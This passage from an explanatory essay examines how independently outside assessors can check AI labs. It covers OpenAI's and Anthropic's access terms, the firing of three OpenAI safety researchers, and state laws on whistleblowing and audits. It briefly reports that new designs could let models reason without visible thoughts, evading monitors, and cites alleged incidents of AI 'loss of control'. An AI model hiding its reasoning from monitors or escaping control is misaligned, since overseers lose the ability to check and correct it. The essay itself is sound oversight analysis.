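Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, replied that the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR that this kind of assessment has no standards yet. That's fair, and no law forced OpenAI to invite anyone in. But Altman used the phrase "employee-like access", and an employee who couldn't read Slack or talk freely to colleagues would find the job very hard. Anthropic had also published better terms a month earlier.

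Even Anthropic's terms leave out model architecture, the internal design of a model. The company says the risk of leaks is too high. That's understandable, but some new designs could let a model reason for longer without writing its thoughts down, which would leave the monitors that read those thoughts with much less to read. An assessor who can't see the design may have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it can reason this way.

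Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of the company's three tiers. SecureBio, in the lowest, does narrowly defined work and needs approval to publish. In October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. That review is useful, but it comes too late to affect any release that relied on the report. OpenAI's programme has the same timing problem. GPT-6.2 came out 75 days after Astra, so the company may well release another model before Apollo's four months are up.

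The labs also choose their assessors and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. A nonprofit can meet both conditions and still need the lab to give it access again next year. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest after factories stopped choosing and paying them, but no AI lab has given up choosing its assessors. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

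An embedded assessor may still help without a veto. An executive who knows that METR will see the raw biology score has less to gain from describing it favourably. This depends on METR seeing the score, which is fairly likely under Anthropic's terms but not under OpenAI's.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

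Each of the three reports being given a different explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang said it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once.

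On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, saying that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. They denied that raising concerns was the reason for the firings, and wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The public answer to an appeal to the board therefore came from management, though the committee may have looked into the matter privately.

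The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, later traced the firings to a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information had reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was involved in the leak. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on Signal.

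Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal against designs that hide a model's reasoning, and that company secrets had been removed from it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which makes the explanation Wang received harder to understand.

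Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thinks the stated reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person. The differences don't prove much, since an inquiry that searches three people's phones and accounts could easily find a different breach by each. But OpenAI hasn't said what the larger breach was, so outsiders can't judge whether it deserved dismissal.

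It's also unknown who made the final decision, whether any confidential information reached Greenblatt, and whether employees who hadn't criticised the company would have kept their jobs. The investigators interviewed other people too. If some of them had used Signal in the same way, had never raised safety concerns and still work at OpenAI, the researchers' account would look much stronger.

OpenAI has fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* names Leopold Aschenbrenner, from the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time on safety. Wang wrote that her group weren't the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". It's hard to say whether safety staff are at greater risk without knowing how many people on other teams OpenAI fires for leaks.

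Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. Six weeks later OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, so his worst fear didn't come true. But he regards the terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise, and he seems to be right.

### Why job protection matters to a check

Suppose five people in a lab know about a dangerous flaw, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it to someone who can act. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 83%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, that figure falls to 23%. Fear also tends to affect everyone at once, because all five have heard about the same firings.

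This affects outside assessors as much as managers. Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but some of them have very likely become more careful. An assessor who asks an OpenAI researcher about a strange test result may now get a shorter answer, even with every formal permission in place.

A lab still has to be able to fire someone who gives away its secrets, so the protection has to come from the procedure. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help both sides, since the company could point to the rule an employee had broken. The lab could also put its reasons in writing and have the board committee approve the dismissal of anyone who tests models or works with assessors, much as the Institute of Internal Auditors advises for a head of audit.

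### What the law requires

The main laws and codes cover parts of this but leave labs a lot of freedom over who reports to whom. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under its eighth commitment, a signatory must make somebody responsible for assessing whether its risk management works, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the company decides how to organise and staff this work. A lab could probably keep its safety teams under the head of research and still comply, provided that someone checks the risk controls and tells the board the results.

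California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally and pass the reports to their directors at least every quarter. This is better than relying on a manager's goodwill, but in the ten-day case a quarterly summary could easily reach the directors after the launch. METR isn't a public authority, so a researcher who speaks to it without permission may get no protection from this part of the law.

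New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, which can show whether a lab follows its own rules but would come too late for most releases.

States can also sue after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations. A court case could make public internal records that no assessor has been allowed to publish, but it would take far longer than any release cycle.

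The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, at least loosely covers all three sources of independence by dealing with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, but thezvi notes that the company didn't mention Altman's promise, which is apparently harder to meet than those commitments.

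A federal law could undo some of the state rules. Wiblin describes a draft bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately, that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. He thinks it would cancel most of what California, Illinois and New York have passed. Under the bill, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again.

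Wiblin criticizes the bill but accepts that Anthropic has a reason to fear giving wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it. He suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the same court, so that a single official couldn't block every attempt to stop a company. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part on state laws. As Wiblin describes the planned changes, states could set standards for evaluators but still couldn't halt a model themselves.
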